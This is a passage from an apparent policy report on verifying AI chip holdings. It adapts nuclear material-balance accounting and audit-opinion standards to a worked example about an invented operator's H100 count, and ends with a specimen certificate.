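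Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service. This matters little to a bank checking whether a borrower has its chips, since Nvidia is independent of the borrower, but much more to a regulator investigating diversion, since Nvidia wants to keep selling abroad. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has already cited the company's own counting in defence of its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation. An outside certifier would need access to the underlying readings and permission to choose chips for inspection, and should not accept a summary from Nvidia as a count.

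### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for detecting the diversion of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not require companies to add location tracking and allowed existing security practices to count as a mechanism.

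In early December 2026, the Act had not yet become law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to publish the final text of the defence bill and pass it, as it has every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had changed little. It is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

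In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for recent chips.

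*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises a practical objection to the March text, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism without requiring that they be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point follows from the fact that a holder that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to introduce the requirement.

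If the department chooses on-site inventories, certifiers would get dated counts that an auditor could test and reuse. Location checks would confirm only chips that are running. The March text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad, so neither mechanism would provide evidence about a holder whose chips have never left the United States. If the one-year deadline remains, certifiers may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the first evidence.

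## Reconciling the count with supply records

The hypothetical operator's certifier can now compare the number of chips on site with the number that suppliers say they delivered. Nuclear inspectors have compared uranium and plutonium accounts in this way for about fifty years. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a company's AI chips, so a certifier would have to borrow the nuclear inspectors' method.

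### The balance used for nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and keeps a separate account for each. From time to time the staff measure everything in an area and compare the total with the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the sum:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

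Nuclear accountants call the result "material unaccounted for". It is positive when the staff find less than the records imply and negative when they find more. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories, calls this balance the cornerstone of nuclear material accounting.

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero, because scales are slightly wrong and some material sticks to the pipes. The accountants therefore calculate its standard error too. If the errors in the four terms are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the squares of the terms' standard errors. For normal operation, the glossary gives expected standard errors of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent for separately stored waste.

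According to the glossary, the difference should be zero in areas that hold nuclear material only as countable objects, such as fuel assemblies. Any other result points to a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. AI chips are also countable. If every supplier listed its serial numbers and the certifier read every label, the balance would produce a list of the specific chips that were missing. The certifier needs statistics, such as a standard error, only where it has had to sample or estimate.

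A common convention is to look for an explanation when the difference exceeds two standard errors. Random error alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the difference doesn't identify the cause, which could be theft, an invoice entered twice, or a standard error set too low. Chips may be missing even when the difference is within two standard errors, because random error is then only a possible explanation.

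### The invented operator's balance

The account starts before either the hypothetical operator or the failed company it bought owned any chips, so the opening stock is zero. Suppliers confirm that they delivered 39,000 H100s to the two companies. This figure has a standard error of 200 because some of the failed company's suppliers could confirm only a payment or a number of servers. The operator has paperwork for 400 disposals.

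| | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Receipts | 39,000 | 200 |
| Removals | 400 | 0 |
| Expected on 30 June 2026 | 38,600 | 200 |
| Counted, adjusted to 30 June 2026 | 38,112 | 76 |
| Unexplained difference | 488 | 214 |

The combined standard error is √(200² + 76²), or about 214. The difference is 2.3 times that, so it needs an explanation.

If no chips were missing and both standard errors were right, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison out of 44. A certifier who knows that the operator seldom recorded its warranty returns could still reasonably think an innocent explanation likely, so 1 in 44 is not the chance that every chip is there. The estimate of 488 missing chips is also uncertain, as two standard errors on either side give a range of about 60 to 916.

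The test would also miss many real losses. An explanation is required only when the gap exceeds 428 chips, and random error can make the gap smaller than the actual loss. A loss would have to reach about 780 chips before the test had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the suppliers' incomplete delivery lists. Reading every serial number in the third hall would remove the error of 76 but reduce the combined error only from 214 to 200. Complete delivery lists would reduce it to 76. The certifier should therefore spend the next week getting those lists from the failed company's suppliers, even though scanning the hall is easier.

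The count of 38,112 is also uncertain because it assumes that the first two halls hold exactly the 30,000 chips on the operator's list. The certifier has tested this only with a sample of 297 chips, which found no discrepancies. That result is consistent with up to 299 missing chips, in which case the gap would be 787 chips. The certifier should also draw up a separate balance for each hall where the delivery addresses allow it, since a surplus in one hall can hide a shortage in another.

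On its own, a gap of 488 H100s is below the US licence threshold, but the top of the range, 916, is above it. The US rule counts only the computing power that restricted companies receive, so whether the operator exceeds the threshold also depends on who its other customers are. If it already rents 270 H100s to a Chinese company and the missing 488 have ended up serving such companies too, the total is 758, which exceeds the threshold.

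MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so 488 chips in one undeclared room would be about thirty times the limit. At the speeds the draft assumes, they could finish a banned training run in about 24 days. Even a result of zero would do little to reassure a treaty partner, because the balance would need a standard error below five to catch a loss of 17 chips reliably.

### Looking for the 488 chips

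The missing H100s would fill 61 eight-chip servers, or about 15 of the third hall's racks. That many servers would be hard to misplace, but several ordinary causes could together explain the gap. A supplier may have recorded a June date for a delivery that reached the hall in July. Some servers may have arrived with fewer than eight working chips. Others may be in a storeroom or with a repair firm.

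Storerooms are worth visiting early because operators have good reason to keep spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines chip failures in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It estimates by simulation that an operator who wants large jobs to have 99.9 per cent availability needs about 5 per cent more machines than the jobs use. For 38,600 chips, that would be 1,930 extra, roughly four times the gap. Delta's H100 servers were also out of action about 0.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, a count made by software query would miss around 270 of 38,600 chips at any given moment.

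The replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald quote comes from the same study. At that rate, an operator with 38,600 chips would replace about 174 a year, and the gap of 488 would represent 2.8 years of replacements that nobody recorded properly.

That rate rests on only six replacements at Delta, four among 448 A100s over 895 days and two among 608 H100s over 146 days. With so few events, the true rate for a fleet like Delta's could plausibly produce anywhere from about 60 to 380 replacements a year among 38,600 chips. The H100s alone had a higher rate of 0.82 per cent, which would mean 318 replacements a year and account for the gap in about eighteen months. But that figure is based on just two replacements, and its plausible range is about 40 to 1,150. Delta's H100s also came in a package with a central processor attached, and they were busy only 41 per cent of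 the time on average. Chips in a commercial hall may well wear out faster.

Replacements can open a gap only if the records count one chip in the exchange and not the other. Suppose the supplier's total of 39,000 includes new chips sent under warranty, while the operator's 400 disposals leave out the broken chips sent back. Each exchange then raises the expected stock by one chip without changing the number in the hall. If the supplier's total covers only original sales, replacements have no effect on the balance. If the 400 disposals are mostly warranty returns, those returns have already been subtracted and can't also explain the gap. The certifier should ask the supplier for its list of returned serial numbers before accepting any rate as an explanation.

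Nuclear material accounting distinguishes corrections from adjustments. A correction fixes an identified mistake or records a better measurement, and it must name the earlier entry that it changes. An adjustment records a difference that remains. If the certifier finds that someone entered an invoice for 80 chips twice, it can correct the receipts and reduce the gap from 488 to 408. It shouldn't lower the receipts by 488 just because replacements could plausibly explain the gap, if no documents support that explanation.

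The gap will also become easier to interpret if the operator seeks further certificates. Nuclear accountants add up the differences from successive periods, and the same method works for chips. Suppose the operator's balance comes out 150 chips short each year, with a standard error of 76 in each count and exact records of deliveries and disposals in between. The first year's shortage is only 1.4 times its standard error of about 107, so counting error could explain it. After five years, the total shortage is 750 chips. Its standard error is still about 107, because each intermediate count closes one year and opens the next, and so cancels out of the total. The shortage is now seven times its standard error. Adding up the years could therefore reveal gradual removal that the annual tests miss.

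### Three declarations with incomplete histories

The hypothetical operator's account starts from zero. Inspectors don't have that advantage when they arrive after a state has run a weapons programme for years, because no outsider has ever checked the opening stock.

According to Harvard's Belfer Center, South Africa accepted comprehensive inspection in September 1991 and then declared its facilities and nuclear material. Other states wanted to know whether the declaration was complete, and the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to find out. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, a team of senior inspectors met with South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna between December 1991 and August 1992, and asked for the historical operating and accounting records.

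The operating records mattered because they described what a plant did, independently of its accounts. Inspectors can use a reactor's log of heat output, for example, to work out how much plutonium it must have made. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a portion rich in uranium-235 and a portion poor in it, so the uranium-235 that went in should equal the total in the two portions that came out. If the declared output is too small, either the records are wrong or some of the product is somewhere else.

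The team found no evidence that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete, but it reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances for both enrichment plants. The IAEA's 1993 report records four further visits. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before inspections began. The agency then examined the weapons programme too, and finally stated that it had found no indication that the original inventory was incomplete, though it did not guarantee that the inventory was complete. A certifier of chips could most usefully copy the team's decision in 1992 to publish the discrepancies alongside a favourable finding.

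Data centres also keep operating records. Delta's scheduling software logged the start, end and assigned machines of every job, and a monitoring program collected readings from every chip each minute, so Cui and colleagues could reconstruct two and a half years of Delta's operation. If the failed company's logs survive on a disk in the invented operator's third hall, they could do much to explain the gap. Logs that record 8,600 chips at work shortly before the takeover would suggest that the missing 488 arrived and later left. If the logs never include more than about 8,100, the suppliers' figures may be too high, or some chips may never have reached the hall. The logs would be weaker evidence of which particular chips were present. Cui and colleagues identified chips by server and slot, and a log of that kind would look the same after someone swapped one chip for another.

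North Korea's case went much worse. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the first inspections found it had processed more than it claimed. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium from several different years, which a single operation couldn't have produced. The agency had no honest record of the earlier operations, and it asked to visit two sites where it suspected their waste was stored. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported to the UN Security Council that it could not verify that no material had been diverted. It gave no corrected total, because the evidence disproved the declaration but wasn't enough to establish how much plutonium North Korea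 had separated.

A chip certifier may discover that an invoice is false without learning how many chips the holder has. For example, the maker's records may show that it built a chip eight months after the date on the holder's invoice.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a team that interviewed officials, took samples and compared documents, and Syria amended its declaration many times in response. The team raised 26 issues, some of them about possible undeclared production and large quantities of agents and munitions whose fate it couldn't confirm. It had settled seven by early 2025, a few months after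 the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. Until then, the OPCW repeatedly said it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, even though everything declared had been destroyed years before. Syria's new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW director-general's latest progress report is the best source for the number of issues still open in 2026, since that number can change quickly with new access to sites and papers.

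The OPCW's two findings are consistent. Inspectors could certify that the stock Syria declared was gone and still decline to certify that Syria had declared everything.

### Stock that never enters the account

Comparing the receipts with the count can reveal a chip only if it appears in one and not the other. If the hypothetical operator had another 2,000 H100s in an unlisted building, bought from a supplier unknown to the certifier, the receipts and the count would both be 2,000 too low, and the unexplained difference would still be 488.

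Baker's review of half a century of nuclear inspections suggests that states that evade inspection tend to do so outside the facilities they declare. As far as the public record shows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard inspection agreements. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons while under those agreements, using secret facilities that inspectors failed to detect. Inspectors also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases by South Korea. In all these cases, the accounts at the declared sites may still have balanced.

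The negotiators of the standard agreement had left this gap open. One explanation Baker collects is that they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, though he notes that experts offer little evidence for any of the explanations. The system changed only after Iraq nearly succeeded. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded discussions from an American national laboratory, attributes the Additional Protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information.

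Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applies, but he calls it nearly untested because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors took samples at three suspected Iranian sites, some of which other states had told them about, and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. They could not have found it from any account that Iran had submitted.

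Establishing completeness takes a long time, even with the extra powers an additional protocol gives inspectors. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For states with only the safeguards agreement, it doesn't report that undeclared facilities are absent. A chip certifier with a contract, a few weeks and access granted by one operator is closer to the IAEA's position in this second group of states. It can check that the count balances for the declared halls, but it depends on outside evidence for anything beyond them.

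Declarations are useful even when the holder may be lying. Baker points out that a detailed declaration is easier to disprove than a vague one, and that liars contradict themselves. When the IAEA investigated a suspected Syrian reactor, Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. A holder who has to give the serial number, supplier, delivery date and rack for each chip has thousands of chances to make a similar mistake.

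Checking serial numbers can also reveal swaps that checking totals would miss. A holder could sell 488 registered chips and replace them with 488 smuggled ones without changing the total. Comparing serial numbers would show that 488 registered chips were missing and that 488 of the chips present had not come from any known supplier. To hide the swap, the holder would also have to forge the labels.

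### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

Chips have serial numbers, and in that respect they are much easier to account for than uranium. The invented operator's combined error of 214 chips is 0.55 per cent of its expected stock, about the same as the 0.5 per cent that the IAEA's glossary gives as the expected error for a plant that makes plutonium fuel. That is a respectable figure for powder but a poor one for objects with serial numbers, and better records could bring it close to zero. Baker notes that American and Soviet inspectors used serial numbers to track missiles under treaties, and that the IAEA uses them for nuclear fuel assemblies.

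Outside the declared halls, the advantage shifts to nuclear inspectors. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, and inspectors can sometimes find traces of them on a wiped surface after the material has gone. A chip stored in a warehouse for a year leaves no such trace, so the certifier needs other evidence, such as a power bill or a witness, which may not be available.

IAEA inspectors can demand a book inventory that already exists, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and make each plant keep accounts. Most owners of AI chips have no such duty. If a state refuses, the IAEA can also report it to the Security Council, while a private auditor has no comparable sanction.

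Chips also change hands more often and more freely than nuclear material. When nuclear material moves between two accounts, both the sender and the receiver record the quantity, and inspectors examine any difference. If a sender states 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, the 5-kilogram difference is recorded in the accounts. A chip, by contrast, may pass through a distributor and two resellers who never compare their records. Losses of chips are also harder to detect in time. The IAEA generally visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. A server can be working in another country within weeks, so an annual balance will often find a loss long after the chips are in use.

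An unexplained difference between the count and the supply records can matter less as it gets older. H100s that go missing in 2026 will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as newer chips replace them, whereas plutonium that went missing in 1992 could still go into a bomb today. An old difference may eventually stop mattering to a lender or a regulator, but it would still matter under a treaty whose limit stays at 16 H100-equivalents, because the missing chips would count the same for as long as they worked.

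Baker is fairly optimistic that, with preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than what nuclear arms control has already managed. But that preparation includes secure mechanisms on the chips and a first, incomplete inspection system with legal powers that governments could extend. The invented operator's certifier has neither. It can already use the arithmetic of the nuclear material balance to detect when recorded chips have gone missing. To find nuclear material that had never been recorded, however, the IAEA needed new legal powers and other governments' intelligence, and a certifier working under a private contract has no substitute for either.

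## Wording the certificate and marking the estimates

The hypothetical operator's certifier has arrived at 38,112 chips, and supply records imply another 488 that it can't find. It must now report both figures in a signed document that a bank or regulator may read in a few minutes. Financial auditors have standard wording for accounts they couldn't fully check, and the people who check companies' emissions reports have rules for estimated data. Nobody seems to have written an equivalent for chips. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed inspection report comes closest, but it covers only verified chips and discrepancies and has no place for quantities the inspector had to estimate.

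### The four conclusions

An auditor with no material reservations gives an unmodified opinion. For other cases, auditors follow *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, one of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). It sets out three modified opinions: qualified, adverse and disclaimer. IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, publishes the standard there.

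The auditor modifies the opinion only if the actual or possible error is too large, which for chips means larger than the agreed tolerance. The auditor then considers how widespread the error is, and whether the evidence proves an error or is too thin to rule one out.

Under the standard, an error is "pervasive" if it isn't confined to particular items, is confined but could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. The definition gives no percentage. One of the standard's examples is a joint venture that makes up over 90 per cent of a group's net assets, which leaves a lot of room for judgement about smaller shares.

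The table applies these rules to an invented holder that lists 30,000 chips and has agreed a tolerance of 500.

| What the certifier finds | Conclusion | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| The holder has lost the purchase file for 2,000 chips, but the server builder's serial numbers match the machines in the racks | Unmodified | "In our opinion, the holder had 30,000 chips" |
| The list includes 900 chips that went back to the maker, and the holder won't correct it | Qualified | "Except for the effects of" this error |
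| A landlord refuses entry to a room said to contain 900 chips | Qualified | "Except for the possible effects of" this gap |
| Delivery records show that 14,000 of the listed chips left before the cut-off date | Adverse | The list "does not present fairly" what the holder had |
| A fire has destroyed the equipment database, and the holder forbids contact with suppliers | Disclaimer | "We do not express an opinion" |

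The first case is probably the most useful to a certifier. Under the standard, being unable to carry out one procedure doesn't limit the audit if another provides enough evidence, and several firms usually have records of the same chip.

IRBA's text also rules out "subject to" in a qualified opinion because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. A certifier shouldn't sign for "38,112 chips, subject to incomplete records", because the records could be missing ten chips or ten thousand. The auditor has to explain why evidence was missing, and has to quantify a known error unless that is impracticable.

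The invented operator's third hall holds 21 per cent of its chips, but the hall's lost files do not call for a disclaimer because the possible error is small. After counting the chips in 40 racks, the certifier has a margin of error of about 153 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the total. If the operator had kept the certifier out, nearly the whole hall would have been in doubt, and a disclaimer would have been reasonable.

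An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, since the two would contradict each other. A certifier who disclaimed the operator's total would therefore need a separate engagement, limited to the listed chips, to give a bank a clean certificate for the first two halls. However, the standard lets an auditor disclaim an opinion on a year's results and cash flows while giving a clean one on the closing financial position. By analogy, a certifier could certify a minimum holding and decline to give an opinion on completeness, as long as the certificate treats them as separate questions.

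These categories are unlikely to change soon. IAASA, the Irish regulator, kept them in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), which applies to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two certifiers can both give an unmodified conclusion after doing very different amounts of work, so assurance standards distinguish two levels of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants defines both in *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), its edition of the international standard for checking sustainability reports, including emissions figures.

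Under reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positively worded opinion that the figures are properly prepared. Under limited assurance, the assurer accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything has come to its attention that suggests a material error. A limited assurance report must include a summary of the work, because a statement that nothing came to the assurer's attention means little to readers who don't know what it checked.

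The standard defines both levels of assurance by professional judgement, without a probability. The 95 per cent confidence from the invented operator's sample of 297 chips is therefore different from reasonable assurance. A certifier could draw a perfect sample and still fall short of reasonable assurance by ignoring signs that the serial-number labels were fake.

For estimated data, limited assurance requires the assurer to evaluate whether the company followed the reporting rules, whether its method is appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes since the last period make sense. The assurer then considers whether to do more. Under reasonable assurance, it must also take at least one of three further steps, such as developing its own figure. These steps are much like a financial auditor's options for estimates.

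Suppose the operator had used the electricity meter to estimate that its third hall held 8,300 chips. Under limited assurance, the certifier could check the formula and ask where the load factor came from. For reasonable assurance, it could test the load factor against the first two halls, or count some racks and compare the result with the estimate.

ISSA 5000 applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though assurers may use it earlier. The international standard-setter, IAASB (2025), withdraws ISAE 3410, the separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, from the same date. ICAEW notes that a country whose law requires its own version of ISAE 3410 may keep using it after that.

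A chip certifier can't claim to comply with either standard, because a chip count is neither sustainability information nor a greenhouse gas statement. ISAE 3000 (Revised), a general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, may be a better formal basis. In its answers to common questions, IAASB (2025) rules that standard out internationally only for sustainability work after the changeover. The certifier would then use the rules for estimates in ISSA 5000 as a model, and should describe them in the certificate as adapted.

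### Reviewing a method or verifying a quantity

A hurried reader will easily mistake "we reviewed the method" for "we verified the quantity". If the operator assumed a load factor of 75 per cent, its estimate for the third hall would be 9,410 chips. A certifier could honestly report that the method was appropriate, because the formula is sound, the arithmetic is right, and 75 per cent is close to what a similar server drew while training a language model. But the rack count gives an upper limit of 8,265 chips, so the estimate would be at least 1,145 too high.

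Antonis Diolas of the accountants' body ACCA, quoted in The Accountant, makes a similar distinction about estimates and forecasts in sustainability reports. He says assurance applies to how a company prepared and disclosed the information, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". This restriction is unavoidable for a forecast, since nobody can inspect next year's emissions. But the number of chips in a building last June is a fact about the past, so a reader may reasonably assume that somebody checked it. ACCA's report makes the assurer responsible for being open about what assurance over an estimate means and what its limits are.

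A certificate should use separate sentences and different verbs for reviews and measurements. "We checked the operator's calculation from its electricity meter" describes a review. "We counted every chip in 40 of the 260 racks" describes a partial measurement, so the total for the hall is still an estimate.

The certificate should also state who made the estimate. ISSA 5000 covers only engagements in which the company produces the figures and the assurer checks them. In the invented operator's third hall, the certifier chose the racks, counted the chips and did the multiplication, so nobody has independently checked the result. A colleague who wasn't involved in the count could recount the chips in a few racks, or the operator could make its own count for the certifier to check.

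### Where the mark has to appear

An estimated quantity looks like any other number once somebody copies it out of context, so the safest rule is to mark it wherever it appears with a short label, such as "E", and the size of the estimated part.

The inventory line needs the most detailed marking, because that is where someone will eventually replace the estimate with a better figure. It should give the quantity, the range, the method, the reason for the gap, the date, and the evidence that would resolve the uncertainty. That last item is easy to leave out, but it lets a relying party judge whether the uncertainty is likely to be temporary or permanent.

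Subtotals need their own marks because the estimated share can vary greatly within one certificate. For the invented operator, the share is 21 per cent overall, zero for the first two halls and 100 per cent for the third. The overall figure would badly mislead a lender whose loan covers only the third hall's chips.

The headline figure needs to show how much of it is estimated, because it is often the only number people quote. "38,112 H100s, of which 8,112 are estimated" is short enough to quote in full in an email or a press report, but people would probably leave out a footnote.

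Certificates will also circulate as data files, and a note in the covering letter is lost when someone imports the file into a spreadsheet. The file should therefore list verified, recorded and estimated quantities in separate columns, so that anyone who adds them up also gets the estimated share. The certifier's digital signature should cover all these columns, so that deleting one invalidates the signature.

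Finally, any total that reuses the figure has to keep the mark. If all the operator's chips are the fastest version of the H100, 38,112 chips are about 603 million TPP, of which 128 million are estimated. Anyone adding up several holders' figures also needs to know the estimation method, because the combined margin depends on it. If ten holders each have a hall like the operator's, with a margin of 153 chips, the combined margin is about 480 chips if the errors are independent, but it could be 1,530 if all ten estimates depend on the same faulty assumption.

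Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave shows why the parts of an estimate should stay visible. It gives a stock of about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 507,000 to 534,000. But the stated parts, 249,000 chips from 2023 and 2024, about 247,000 installed in 2025 and 79,000 bought but still waiting for power, add up to 575,000, well above the range. The 79,000 may be a count of H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Epoch AI's total in that unit rises by a similar amount, 71,000, when it includes the waiting chips. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because Epoch AI published the parts and the method.

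### A specimen certificate

The invented operator's certificate needs five figures, all of which follow from the sample, the rack count and the supply records.

| Figure | Derivation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 30,000 listed + 8,112 estimated in the third hall | 38,112 |
| Estimated share | 8,112 ÷ 38,112 | 21% |
| Floor | 29,700 in the first two halls + 7,959 in the third | 37,659 |
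| Ceiling | 38,600 expected from supply records + 2 × 200 | 39,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 38,600 − 38,112 | 488 |

The floor is the sum of two lower limits. The sample leaves a 5 per cent chance that the first two halls hold fewer than 29,700 chips, and the rack count leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the third hall holds fewer than 7,959. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is therefore at most 7.5 per cent, so the certifier can claim at least 92.5 per cent confidence in the floor.

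The ceiling is two standard errors above the stock that supply records imply. Two standard errors come to 400 chips, which is also the number of documented disposals, so the ceiling happens to equal the 39,000 chips that suppliers delivered. The ceiling covers only chips from suppliers who replied to the certifier.

Suppose the parties agreed at the start on a tolerance of 500 chips. The floor is 453 below the best estimate, so the sampling errors alone don't require a qualified conclusion. The unexplained difference does, because its range goes up to about 916. The certificate could then read as follows:

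> **Certificate of compute holdings (specimen for an invented operator)**
>
> On 30 June 2026, the operator held 38,112 Nvidia H100s, of which 8,112 (21 per cent) are estimated (E). This includes every H100 that we know the operator runs, whoever owns it. The floor is 37,659, with at least 92.5 per cent confidence. The ceiling is 39,000 for chips from the suppliers who replied to us, and we give no ceiling for chips from any other source. Supply records imply that the operator should have another 488 chips, which we did not find and have not included in the 38,112. Our conclusion is therefore qualified. Except for the possible effects of this unexplained difference, in our opinion 38,112 is within 500 of the number of H100s that the operator held from the suppliers who replied. We express no opinion on chips from any other source. We verified a random sample of 297 of the 30,000 chips listed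 in the first two halls, and the other 29,703 are recorded entries. In the third hall, we counted the chips in 40 of 260 racks and estimated the rest.

An attached schedule would give the details for the estimate and for the difference.

| | Third hall (E) | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 8,112, included in the total | 488, excluded from the total |
| Range | 7,959 to 8,265 | About 60 to 916 |
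| Method | Average of 40 random racks × 260 | Deliveries − disposals − count |
| Reason for the gap | The failed company's purchase files are lost | Not known; some suppliers could confirm only payments or servers |
| Date | Counted in September 2026, adjusted to 30 June | 30 June 2026 |
| What would settle it | Reading every serial number in the hall | Complete delivery lists and the makers' lists of returned chips |

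The specimen marks the whole third hall as estimated, although the certifier physically counted 1,248 chips there. If the certifier had also read and confirmed their serial numbers, it could have listed those chips as verified, reducing the estimated share to 18 per cent.

A misleading certificate could use the same evidence:

> We certify that the operator held 38,112 Nvidia H100s on 30 June 2026.

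The number is the certifier's best estimate, but almost any reader would misunderstand it. A bank would take it as a minimum, although the evidence supports a floor 453 chips lower. A treaty partner would take it as a maximum, when even the limited ceiling is 888 chips higher. Because the figure isn't rounded, both would probably assume that someone had counted every chip, and neither would learn that 488 chips may be missing.

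### Leaving entries out, marking them or refusing to sign

The certifier could have left the third hall's undocumented chips out of the total and certified 30,000 chips. This method is simple and hard to dispute, and a bank that wants only a minimum figure might prefer it. But it would make no sense under a cap on holdings, because a holder could lower its certified total by destroying invoices.

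The certifier could also have refused to certify anything until the operator found the missing files. Refusal gives holders the strongest reason to keep good records. But the failed company's files may no longer exist, and the operator didn't lose them. A relying party would get no information about 30,000 chips that the certifier had tested. The operator might also hire a less demanding certifier.

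Including the estimate and marking it as one gives the reader the most information, but readers may ignore the mark, and holders may come to see estimates as an acceptable substitute for records. Still, marking seems the best default if the certifier has direct evidence of the quantity and the range is narrow enough for the relying party's decision. For a cap, the certifier should refuse to give a ceiling if unrecorded chips could exceed the tolerance, even when it can sign the other figures.

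Under ISSA 5000, if a company has already disclosed a matter that is fundamental to understanding its figures, the assurer can draw attention to it in an "Emphasis of Matter" paragraph without modifying the conclusion. If the invented operator's own inventory showed the third hall as an estimate, with its range, the certifier could use such a paragraph for that line. An Emphasis of Matter paragraph would not be enough for the 488 chips, because the evidence for them is incomplete.

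The standard also requires such a paragraph when the company prepared the figures under rules designed for a specific purpose, to warn that the figures may not suit other purposes. A certificate written for a lender should include a similar warning, because it could reach a regulator who needs a ceiling.

### The incentive to lose records

Accepting estimates can let a dishonest holder benefit from losing records. Suppose the invented operator still had the failed company's files, with serial numbers, and 488 of the chips listed were missing. The certifier could identify each missing chip and ask where it went. Without the files, the certifier has only an estimated difference, with a standard error of 214, that late deliveries or unrecorded repairs might explain.

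The certifier can reduce this incentive by treating gaps according to their cause. ISA 705 distinguishes evidence missing because of events beyond the company's control, such as the destruction of records, from evidence that management withholds. If management imposes a limit that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask it to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor must inform the people who oversee it and look for other evidence. If there is none and the possible effect is both material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw if possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A refusal may also change the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud.

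Destroyed records are harder to handle, because a holder can destroy them on purpose and blame a flood. The certifier should ask when the loss happened, who reported it and whether the holder gained from it. The certifier can also require the holder to state in writing that it has provided all relevant information. Under ISSA 5000, an assurer that doesn't receive such a statement must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

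A holder's motive for not having records is often impossible to prove, so an estimate should normally leave the holder worse off than a record would. The holder can pay for the extra counting, and a relying party can use the unfavourable end of the range, much as American power plants must report worse substitute values when their monitors fail too often. Limiting the estimated share would also help. A scheme might accept 21 per cent in an operator's first certificate after a takeover but only 5 per cent in the next. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has tested what limit would change holders' behaviour.

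### What the holder may keep secret

A detailed certificate could reveal where a company keeps its most valuable equipment, how fast it is expanding and which customers it serves. The company may therefore want a short public certificate and a confidential schedule for named relying parties. That is reasonable if the public certificate still gives the estimated share, the range, the unexplained difference and the type of conclusion. The public certificate could call the sites "hall A" and "hall B" without weakening any of these disclosures.

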